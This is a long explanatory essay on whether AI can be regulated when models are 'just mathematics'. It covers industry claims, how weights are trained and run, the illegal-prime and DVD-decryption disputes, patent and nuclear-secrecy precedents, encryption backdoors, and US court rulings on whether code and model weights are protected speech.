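# The argument that AI cannot be regulated because models are just mathematics

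## The argument, its four claims and what an AI model is

Opponents of AI laws often argue that governments cannot regulate AI because a model is only mathematics. They point out that a model consists of numbers, that anyone can copy those numbers at almost no cost, that researchers work on models in many countries, and that American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. They conclude that a law aimed at models will fail, in practice or in court. Investors have raised versions of this objection against President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest models.

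### Andreessen's account

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Marc Andreessen, who helped create the first widely used web browser and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings he had had with Biden officials that May. He said he had told the officials that the mathematics of AI was already taught everywhere, and that they had replied that the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they played a key part in his decision to endorse Donald Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). Weiss's outlet, The Free Press, published the interview as *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, with a note that Andreessen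 and his wife had been small seed investors in the outlet.

The officials' reply is Andreessen's paraphrase of a private conversation, and other tellings of it differ. In July 2024, on the partners' own podcast, he gave a version that he called "verbatim". Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, quotes this version, in which the government had made areas of physics into state secrets and would now classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Horowitz told the story again in February 2026, to AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. In his version, Horowitz himself raises the objection, and an official he does not name answers "Yes, we can do that", citing the nuclear physics of the 1940s. That official is describing a legal power to classify research, which the government has held over nuclear weapons data since 1946, whereas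 the officials in Andreessen's version are announcing a plan to classify AI research.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was asked about the meetings in a March 2025 podcast interview (Metacast, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*). He said he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had talked about start-ups and competition. He neither confirmed nor denied the account, but the interviewer had played him a clip about start-ups, not the remark about physics. Officials' public statements at the time suggested that there was no such plan. At a Washington think tank on 9 December 2024, Buchanan described a "light touch" and said that the government had "very little control over what companies put out" (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). A month later, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that AI, unlike atomic weapons, had developed outside government and its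 security clearances (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

Andreessen's related claim about start-ups also became stronger between tellings. In the July podcast, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes, the partners complained about a forecast, that the White House thought only a few companies "will be able to field big models". By December he was describing a policy under which AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reprinted those words when Trump's AI adviser David Sacks endorsed the clip in March 2026 with the word "True". Buchanan did think that the economics of large models would push the industry towards big companies, but he said that the administration had resisted this. Perhaps Andreessen heard a prediction as a threat. Public statements cannot settle what somebody said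 in a closed meeting, and the merit of the objection doesn't depend on whether anybody made the remark. Judging the objection does require some knowledge of what a model is.

### What a model is

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is in physical terms a large file. The file holds the model's weights: numbers, often billions or trillions of them, that fix how the model behaves. To produce an answer, software turns the user's words into lists of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of layers. In a simple layer it multiplies the incoming list *x* by a table of weights *W* and applies a fixed function *f* to the result:

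y = f(Wx)

Multiplying lists by tables is linear algebra, which universities teach to first-year students. In the July podcast, Andreessen worried that linear algebra could become a state secret. A textbook contains the formula but not the numbers in *W*, so a student who learns the formula still doesn't have a model.

Those numbers come from training. Software starts with random weights, gives the model a passage of text and has it predict the next word. It measures the error, *L*, and then moves each weight *w* a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

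w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. To train a leading model, the software repeats the procedure over trillions of words on many thousands of specialised chips. Buchanan compared the finished weights to the strengths of the connections between neurons in a brain, but stressed that this was "the loosest possible analogy".

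Engineers measure the size of a training run in compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a16z partner Midha (2024) argues against the California bill and compares compute to the amount of steel in a car, which separates a truck from a sedan but is little guide to what either can do. This total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed. Midha's interviewer claimed that a 1990s Macintosh G4 had enough computing power to fall under the bill, and Midha called this a great example. The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations over a whole training run, which would take a computer performing a billion operations a second about three billion years.

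Once the weights exist, a developer can train them further for a short time on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can turn a general model into a legal assistant, for example, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, but every answer takes up time on a chip, so a company with millions of users needs data centres even if it does no more training.

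Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider. Users send it questions and get answers back without holding the weights, and the company can change the model, refuse a customer or switch the service off. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within days of its launch in June 2026, after a letter from the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, copies on other people's machines would have kept working.

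A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap external drive. Buchanan said that publishing the weights makes it much easier for other developers to build on a model, because they have "the raw thing", but also lets users remove its safeguards quite easily. He also insisted that "open source" is the wrong name for most of these models, since their developers publish the weights but not the code behind them. In its summer 2024 report on open-weight models, the administration found no evidence yet that justified restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop people from releasing models on the internet.

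A model's weights are a file. Training, fine-tuning and inference are activities that happen in buildings, on chips that somebody owns. Hosting a model is a business with customers and a bank account. Publishing the weights is a single act that the developer cannot undo. People who call AI "just math" are usually thinking of the formula or the file, but many of the rules they object to apply to an activity or a business.

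### Four claims in one

The objection as people make it in debate contains at least four claims:

- (a) The mathematics claim: models are mathematics, and mathematics is not a thing that law can govern.
- (b) The speech claim: publishing weights is speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects it.
- (c) The copying claim: copying a file is too cheap for any government to stop.
- (d) The offshore claim: research and rivals are abroad, where the law in question does not reach.

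Horowitz makes the mathematics claim in its purest form, telling the official that if you regulate the models, "you're just regulating math". If he is right, a rule on models is confused because it tries to govern the wrong kind of thing, as a law against the number seven would. His firm's policy staff make a more modest argument. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, want rules on harmful use and none on the development of models, and Midha wants "zero liability at the model layer" together with action against malicious users. Both positions accept that law can govern AI but dispute where it should apply.

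If the speech claim is right, a rule would be unconstitutional however well it worked. Midha comes close to this claim when he compares models to databases and other tools that help people express themselves, but he draws no legal conclusion. The legal case rests on rulings from the 1990s onwards in which US courts treated source code as speech, so it has no direct force against EU or Chinese laws.

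Someone who makes the copying claim can accept that a rule is coherent and lawful and still think it useless. Andreessen made the claim after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he welcomed the release as a near-guarantee that officials who wanted to control AI would fail, and put it in the free tradition of the internet. In March, Buchanan said he thought DeepSeek was still short of computing power. The two views are compatible because anyone can copy R1, but training its successor requires chips that copying does not provide.

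The offshore claim also concludes that regulation would be useless, but for a different reason. Midha predicted that liability for developers would "drive AI development underground or offshore" and that founders would move to friendlier jurisdictions. Both predictions concern people the law can reach now. He also warned of adversary countries that are not slowing down, whose developers were never within its reach. A state might keep its own developers at home by offering them chips or customers they cannot find elsewhere, and still have no control over a foreign laboratory.

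Because the claims differ in kind, answering one does not answer the others, and speakers often move between them without saying so. Horowitz does this in his own story. He objects that regulating models means regulating mathematics, and the official answers with a precedent, the classification of nuclear physics. Horowitz then tells his interviewer that classification "didn't work", because the Soviet Union obtained the design of the bomb anyway. That may be a fair point about secrecy, but it belongs to the copying and offshore claims. It also half concedes the mathematics claim, since classification could fail only if the government had first made a law about physics. The official's precedent bears only on whether the government has the power to regulate. It doesn't show that secrecy would work for a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

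### Naming what the rule controls

Which of the four claims matters depends on what the rule controls. Most AI rules control one or more of five things.

| What the rule controls | Example | Claims that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| A file | A licence requirement for sending weights abroad | Speech, copying |
| A training run | A duty to test any model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations | Mathematics, offshore |
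| A chip | A licence requirement for selling AI chips to foreign buyers | Offshore |
| A company | A duty to give the government the results of safety tests | Offshore, sometimes speech |
| A use | A ban on fraud with cloned voices | Copying, sometimes speech |

The copying claim is a strong objection to a rule on files but a very weak one to a rule on chips, because nobody can download a chip. It also matters in the last row, because a fraudster can run a copied model at home, where no company is watching, so the police have to catch the fraud itself. The duty on companies in the fourth row has existed in practice. Biden's executive order required developers to share safety-test results. Buchanan called it the closest thing to regulation that the administration did, and said it applied only to the top few laboratories. Trump repealed the order in 2025.

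With the object named, six questions follow, in this order:

1. Does the rule govern mathematics as such, or something people do with it?
2. Does it restrict speech that the Constitution protects?
3. How much evasion can it tolerate and still achieve its purpose?
4. If the weights are already in circulation, what remains within its reach?
5. Can developers escape it by moving abroad?
6. How far can it rest on control of computing power?

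Some rules control two things at once, and the questions have to be answered separately for each. SB 1047, for example, set a threshold for training runs and also made companies liable for what others did with their models.

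## Step 1: Test the claim that mathematics cannot be regulated

The strongest version of the mathematics claim has correct premises but a false conclusion. A model is a function, and its weights are stored coefficients that determine the result. A parliament cannot change that result, any more than it can make seven an even number. Nor can it stop somebody who knows the coefficients from working out the answer with a pencil, though this would take many lifetimes. The false conclusion is that a law on models would therefore be a law on what is true, or on what people may think. The easiest way to see why it is false is to take literally the idea that a model is a number.

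### One very long number

Take the 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion weights again. Each weight takes up 16 bits, or binary digits, which makes 1.12 trillion bits in all. Written in a row, the bits form one whole number in binary. Multiplying the count of bits by the base-10 logarithm of 2 gives the length of that number in ordinary decimal digits:

1.12 × 10^12 × 0.30103 ≈ 3.37 × 10^11

The model is an integer of about 337 billion digits, which would fill some 112 million pages at 3,000 digits a page.

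Every other computer file is an integer too, as *illegal prime*, an entry on the prime-number reference site PrimePages, points out. That includes films, a bank's records of what its customers owe, and engine designs stolen from a manufacturer's server. Courts punish people who falsify bank records or steal designs, and doing so does not outlaw arithmetic. If being a number put a file beyond the law, most fraud and copyright law would have stopped applying once records and creative works were stored on computers. Calculating doesn't set models apart either, since payroll software and computer viruses also calculate.

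### The illegal prime

In 2001 Phil Carmody, who had long experience of finding large primes, wanted to put a program called DeCSS somewhere the law could not sensibly ban it. DeCSS unscrambles DVDs, which film studios scramble with a system called CSS. Somebody released the program anonymously in October 1999, and the studios' trade body sued to stop people from distributing it.

He compressed the program's source code into a small file and read the file as an integer, *k*. He then looked for a prime number that started with the same bits:

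k × 256² + X

Multiplying by 256² adds two empty bytes to the end of the file, and X, a number from 1 to 65,535, fills them. Software that unpacks compressed files ignores anything after the end of the data, so each number still unpacks to DeCSS. Carmody estimated that each candidate had roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of being prime, so he could expect about twenty primes from the odd values of X alone. X = 2083 gave him a prime with 1,401 digits. Anyone could do the same with any short file, including a list of stolen passwords.

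Carmody then made a longer, 1,905-digit version because the PrimePages archive accepted only primes of record size. In *Illegal Prime Number?* (2001), he argued that nobody could sensibly delete the number from the archive, since it would still be prime whatever the studios thought of it. Caldwell, the professor who ran the archive, wrote in a note on the shorter number, *48565...29443 (1401-digits)* (2001), that distributing the source code was illegal in the United States, so "surely" the number was illegal too.

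The American court order did not mention any number. According to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, it covered "any computer program, file or device" that people could use to unscramble protected DVDs and copy them. A person who sends a friend the prime and explains how to unpack it is handing over a working program, and the order is aimed at that. Whether it also reached a mathematician who listed the number among other primes is a fair question. Carmody himself seems to have thought that it might: he wrote that if things turned sour, Caldwell should replace the numbers with a placeholder. He added that the publicity had made it impossible to remove every trace of them. That is the copying claim, and a good example of it, but it owes nothing to the number's being prime. (Whether the program was also speech was a separate dispute.)

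### Where the bits came from

The computer scientist Matthew Skala later explained why Carmody and the studios were talking past each other. Skala (2004), in *What Colour are your bits?*, uses the word "Colour" for facts about where a file came from and what people are doing with it. He borrowed the term from a role-playing game in which everything has a colour-coded security clearance. Colour matters a great deal in law, but the bits themselves don't contain it.

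His first example is a friend's joke about John Cage's silent composition *4'33"*. The friend had a software synthesiser perform another piece of that length with the volume at zero and saved it as an MP3. The file was identical, bit for bit, to one made by compressing the same length of plain silence, but the friend insisted that only his was a recording of Cage's work. To a computer scientist this is nonsense, because two identical files are the same file. However, lawyers make such distinctions all the time. If two articles contain the same sentence, one writer may have come up with it by chance and the other may have pasted it, and only the second has a copyright problem.

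Skala then takes on a program called Monolith, whose designers thought they had defeated copyright. Monolith combines a copyrighted file A with a public file B by writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match, an operation called exclusive-or:

C = A ⊕ B, and therefore C ⊕ B = A

The designers argued that nobody could own the new file C because it looks like noise. But anyone who has C and B can recover A. Skala answers that the designers switched between legal and mathematical rules as it suited them. In law, C came from A, and giving people C is a way of giving them A, even though a random number generator could have produced the same file. People who call AI "just math" often make a similar switch. They start with something a company did, describe the result as a number, and then ask how a number can break the law.

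Mathematicians also care about where numbers come from, at least in cryptography. A cipher that depends on random keys is safe only if the keys came from a random source, even though nobody can tell by looking at the number 2 whether it came from rolling a die or from counting.

The same is true of weights. Suppose two people hold identical copies of a weight file, and one bought a licence while the other broke into the developer's servers. A court cannot tell from the files which person is the thief, but it can easily tell from emails, server logs and witnesses. Similarly, an inspector enforcing a rule on training runs needs the developer's records, because the finished file does not show how many operations went into it or whether anybody tested the model.

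Skala's essay also argues that Colour does not exist inside a computer. Engineers can tag a file with who may copy it, but the tag is only more bits, and somebody can remove it. A law can therefore hold people responsible for what they do with a file, but legislators can't rely on the file itself to enforce that law.

### Formulas and patents

Courts have most often had to decide what counts as mathematics in patent cases. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary notation to another, because the patent would in effect have covered the formula itself. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), it allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber that used a well-known equation to calculate when to open the press. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer is not enough to make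 it patentable.

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, asked the US patent commissioner in a letter to reconsider patents on computational processes (Knuth, 1994; reprinted in FFII's *Donald Knuth and Software Patents*, 2003). He argued that separating mathematical from nonmathematical algorithms "makes no sense" to a computer scientist, since all algorithms are equally mathematical. He compared the attempt to a nineteenth-century Indiana bill that would have fixed the value of pi by law.

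The latest British case partly supports him. Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a system that uses a neural network to recommend music or videos likely to produce a similar emotional response. DLA Piper's *Patentability of AI* (2026) explains that British law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs from patents only "as such". The patent office refused the application, the High Court sided with the company, and the Court of Appeal restored the refusal. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Court of Appeal. The judges endorsed a description of a neural network as "an abstract model" that applies mathematical operations to numbers, and held that it is a computer program. According to IPPT's *Artifical Neural Networks are “programs for computers* (2026), a digest of the judgment, this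 holds even when the manufacturer has fixed the weights in a circuit. But the exclusion did not apply, because the company had claimed a system, which needs hardware to run on.

The judges called this a "very low hurdle". They sent the application back to the patent office for further tests, one of which they declined to define in detail, so the company still had no patent. Inspecting an algorithm cannot show that it is not mathematics, and four rulings that went back and forth, followed by a test that almost any machine passes, suggest that Knuth was right about how hard the line is to draw.

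But his objection applies to laws that sort algorithms into kinds, and most AI rules don't do that. A duty to test a model before release applies whether or not anyone calls the model mathematical. Patent law also only decides who may own an idea and charge others for using it. Judges who refuse to let anyone own a formula are making a legal rule about mathematics, and they could have made a different one.

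### Nuclear secrets

The official in Horowitz's story pointed to nuclear physics, where American law has come closest to controlling knowledge itself. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, on their reading, it is classified from the moment somebody conceives it, even if that person is a physicist working privately. But the category is far narrower than the whole areas of physics Andreessen described, and the Act mainly prohibits conduct. It forbids people to communicate the data when they have reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

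The government enforced that prohibition in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors had asked the Department of Energy to check the draft's technical details. The department asked for cuts, the editors refused, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin dealt with several arguments that now come up about AI. The defendants said the information was already public, but he found that some of it was not and that putting the scattered parts together had taken skill. He thought publication probably would not let just anyone build a bomb: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He met the objection that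 other countries would eventually get the bomb by replying that "time itself may be very important". He also conceded that a good physicist could learn a lot by calculation alone, and mentioned G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. No statute could have kept Taylor from doing that calculation, but Warren's order applied only to publishing.

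The order did not last. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the secret, and the Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then a private citizen, Charles Hansen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts, the government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. The appeals court therefore never settled whether the injunction was constitutional. The government lost because copies got out. The dispute before Warren had been about danger, press freedom and what was already public, and nobody needed to claim that physics was false or outside the law.

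### When a rule asks for the impossible

The mathematics claim does have one good use, as an objection to rules that require something mathematically impossible. The best-known example is from Australia, where Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull announced a law in July 2017 that would oblige technology companies to help police read encrypted messages. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages. When a journalist asked whether the laws of mathematics wouldn't trump the laws of Australia, Turnbull replied that mathematical laws were "very commendable" but that only Australian law applied in Australia (*Press Conference with the Attorney-General*, 2017).

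Critics made fun of this at once. The security expert Schneier (2017), in *Australia Considering New Law Weakening Encryption*, joked that Turnbull would next legislate that pi equals 3.2. Mathews (2017), in *At least mathematics is commendable*, wrote that the plan, to the extent that it was not "technically impossible", threatened everyone's privacy and safety. But Turnbull was right that a government can order a company to keep copies of its customers' keys or to stop offering end-to-end encryption, and mathematics does not prevent the company from obeying. Such an order might be a terrible idea, and Human Rights Watch's *Encryption and Human Rights* (2017), a letter to Turnbull, asked him not to ban such encryption or make companies weaken their security.

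Turnbull also said that he did not want a back door, and when reporters asked how companies should provide access without one, he said: "That's a matter for them." Here the critics have a case. Decryption is a function of two things, a key *k* and a scrambled message *c*:

m = D(k, c)

The output *m* is the readable message, and the function has no third input for a warrant. A spare key that opens a message for a detective also opens it for a burglar who has copied the key. In Skala's terms, lawful access is a Colour. A company can lock the spare key in a vault and vet the staff who use it, but then the protection depends on the vault and the staff, which can fail. No cipher exists that only the police can ever break, so nobody could comply with a rule that required one.

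Schneier's other objection, that clever criminals would move to another app, is about evasion and would hold even if the cipher were possible. Turnbull more or less granted it when he said there was no quick fix for groups with their own encryption. Another part of his plan would have avoided the mathematical problem by letting police, under a lawful order, remotely monitor a suspect's device, where messages are displayed in readable form.

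Rewriting a rule as an instruction to a particular person, then describing that person obeying it, helps show whether the rule is impossible or governs conduct. If no such description is possible, however much money the person has, the rule is defective. Such rules usually require that a function give different outputs for identical inputs, or that a file's history be recoverable from the file alone.

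| Demand | What obeying it would take | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A messaging company must keep copies of its users' keys | Storing the keys and guarding them | Yes, at a cost to security |
| A cipher must open for the police and nobody else | A function that gives different results for the same key and message | No |
| A developer must test its model before release | Staff, chips and time | Yes |
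| A detector must identify every AI-written sentence from its words alone | A way to tell apart identical sentences, one by a person and one by a model | No |
| An open-weight model must answer only people with lawful purposes | Weights that respond to a fact missing from the user's input | No |

The last demand makes more sense for a hosted model, because the company that runs it can check who its customers are before passing their questions to the model. No check can show what a customer is thinking, but requiring a business to carry one out is ordinary.

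Some demands fall in between, such as a law requiring a developer to guarantee that its model will never help anyone make a weapon. No theorem rules out such a guarantee in the way that simple logic rules out a police-only cipher, but engineers may not know how to achieve it. The developer can then fairly object to the standard, and the legislature can respond by requiring specified tests or reasonable precautions instead of a guarantee. A developer who says that a duty is mathematically impossible should be able to name the step that nobody could carry out.

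## Step 2: Check whether the rule restricts protected speech

The usual speech argument is that courts have held that code is speech, a model is code, and therefore a model is speech. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this argument as a reason why limits on published weights would face "genuine constitutional barriers". A bolder version is based on a model's output. In Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that once people admit that AI output is speech, "almost all regulation of AI is ipso facto illegal", though he expects the Supreme Court to side with the government anyway.

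Courts have held that some code is speech when people use it to communicate. It doesn't follow that a model is speech, even if a model is code. Calling a model code is also imprecise, because a model consists of a fairly short program that people wrote and a very large set of weights that nobody wrote. Even if a model were speech, the government could still regulate it to some extent, since American courts uphold many laws that burden speech.

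All of this is United States law. European courts ask instead whether a limit on free expression is proportionate.

### Coverage and the tests

A judge first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity. It covers printing a newspaper, for example, but not pouring concrete for a data centre. If the activity is not covered, the government needs little more than a rational reason for its rule. Otherwise, the rule may still stand, but it has to pass a harder test.

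Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech because of what it communicates, such as a ban on criticising the mayor. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which it usually fails to do.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that aim at something other than speech and burden it only incidentally. The standard test comes from the Supreme Court case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, published by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, sets out its requirements. The rule must be within the government's powers, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and burden speech no more than is essential. O'Brien lost because the government had punished him for destroying a card it needed to run the draft,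 and would have done so whatever his message was.

A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops people from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the injunction against *The Progressive* was a rare, temporary exception. A licensing scheme can also be a prior restraint, since officials can suppress a work by never answering the application. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing board must decide quickly, must itself go to court if it wants to forbid a film, and must get a prompt ruling from a judge.

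The outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Suppose a state bans publishing the weights of any model that gives substantial help in making nerve agents. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has a strong position because preventing poisonings is an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the ban need not be the least restrictive measure that would work. Under strict scrutiny, if the challengers propose controlling the chemicals or prosecuting poisoners instead, the state must prove that those measures would not be enough.

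### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a military item and required a licence to export it. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or the academic paper describing it. Source code is text that programmers write and other programmers can read. Software turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1996 a federal district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and that requiring a licence to publish them was an unconstitutional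 prior restraint. The judge also thought that object code counted as language.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, on narrower grounds. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and to check one another's work, and it gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool". The Ninth Circuit later agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government settled, Bernstein was free to post his work, and the rehearing never took place. The most famous code-as-speech opinion therefore has no legal force, but lawyers and judges still cite its reasoning.

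Phil Karn, an engineer, lost a similar case. The State Department had told him that anyone could export the printed edition of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but that a disk containing the same source code needed a licence. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a district judge in Washington assumed that the code on the disk was speech and upheld the licence requirement under the O'Brien test. He reasoned that the government was concerned about what a foreign computer could do with the disk, not about Schneier's ideas. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the export rules had changed, without deciding the speech question.

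Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work, but export rules restricted this. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The court said a lower court should apply intermediate scrutiny to the rules and consider what the code did. It did not decide whether the rules would pass, and by then the government had loosened them, more because of evasion than free speech.

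The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thought the reasoning in *Junger* proved too much. The best way to explain a new padlock is to let somebody take it apart, so a padlock is also an expressive means of exchanging ideas about itself. The same is true of everything else, even a kick in the shins. If that were enough for First Amendment protection, the law could no longer distinguish speech from conduct.

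### DVDs and printable guns

The dispute over DeCSS, the DVD program that Carmody hid in a prime number, led to a final ruling. Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, had posted the program's source code and object code online. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans the distribution of tools for breaking copy protection, and won an injunction against posting the program. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code are speech when one programmer uses them to inform another, but held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. Although Corley's code was speech, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the injunction, because the law restricted DeCSS for its ability to make a computer decrypt a DVD.

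The latest ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The company fought federal export restrictions for years and settled with the State Department in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a Richmond law journal, recounts that in the same year New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing its files, and the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

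In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected the company's challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Anyone who invokes the amendment must show that the particular use of code the law burdens is expressive. Defense Distributed had argued that all code was protected, and its complaint grouped plain text files, drawings and printer-ready files together without explaining what anybody expressed with them. The company had declined the district court's offer to let it add those facts. So nobody has decided whether the gun files would count as speech if the company described them properly.

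Krause also reread the older cases and concluded that none of them held that everything written in code is speech. In her account, the Ninth Circuit looked at how cryptographers actually used source code, the Sixth Circuit required only that expressive use be possible, and the Second Circuit asked who was communicating with whom.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless read the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, because the court accepted that code can qualify as protected speech. The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code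 without more", arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. By late September the justices had told New Jersey to respond but had not agreed to hear the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If they do hear it, their decision could replace most of the law described here.

### Are weights speech?

None of these cases was about weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, argues that weights are not speech because people do not use them to convey ideas to one another. A programmer can read the source code of a toy model in a minute, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at the numbers that training produces. Those numbers are meant for a computer to use in inference. On this view, weights are more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit declined to protect, than like Snuffle.

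Rozenshtein concedes that somebody might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, as O'Brien burned his draft card, and that intermediate scrutiny would then apply. He also concedes that restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not protected. He thinks the second point matters little because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That was a fair description in 2024, but it becomes less accurate as more people run open-weight models themselves, since a hosted model is not a full substitute.

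In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a reply to critics of California's SB 1047, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that no human writes the weights. Under Supreme Court doctrine, conduct counts as expression if someone means to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. Publishing billions of unreadable numbers seems to meet neither condition. The three disagree about whether SB 1047 was a good bill, which gives their agreement on the legal question more weight.

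The best case on the other side comes from Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, separates the algorithms that run a model from its weights. He argues that the algorithms are instructions, so courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to them, as they do to instructions for making drugs. But the weights of a language model are data representing a huge body of human writing, and developers choose which writing goes in and how much each part counts. The Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), even when a company curates it with algorithms. Paradis concludes that weights are "pure speech" and that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny. He doesn't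 extend the argument to models of protein folding or the game of Go.

He also answers the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, and music is protected without stating any idea. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so its weights carry a point of view.

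The comparison with a disc is imperfect, because a disc plays back the songs somebody recorded, while a model returns sentences that no one chose to put there. Paradis grants that models abstract far more than ordinary compression does, but doubts that this matters under current doctrine. His distinction between data and instructions is also hard to apply. The computer does treat *W* as data in the formula y = f(Wx). But a model that answers chemistry questions and one that writes limericks may use the same *f*, so that only their weights make them behave differently. If a court asks what the file enables a computer to do, as the Second Circuit did with DeCSS, it will hardly matter whether the weights are called data or instructions.

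His argument is more persuasive against laws that single out a point of view. A state that banned publishing models trained on socialist literature would be suppressing ideas, however the weights are classified. But a rule triggered by a model's ability to design a pathogen does not depend on which opinions the model's developers selected.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, reach almost the opposite conclusion from Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another, but does not protect the weights.

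| Source | Weights | Algorithms | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | Generally not speech | Readable source code can be speech | Users may have a right to use models |
| Lawfare (with Salib and Bloomfield) | Almost never speech | Some code is speech | Generally not human speech, but some protection for tools and listeners |
| Paradis | Pure speech in language models, strict scrutiny | Usually intermediate scrutiny | Left open |
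| Mark and Scher | Probably not speech | Probably speech | The user's speech |

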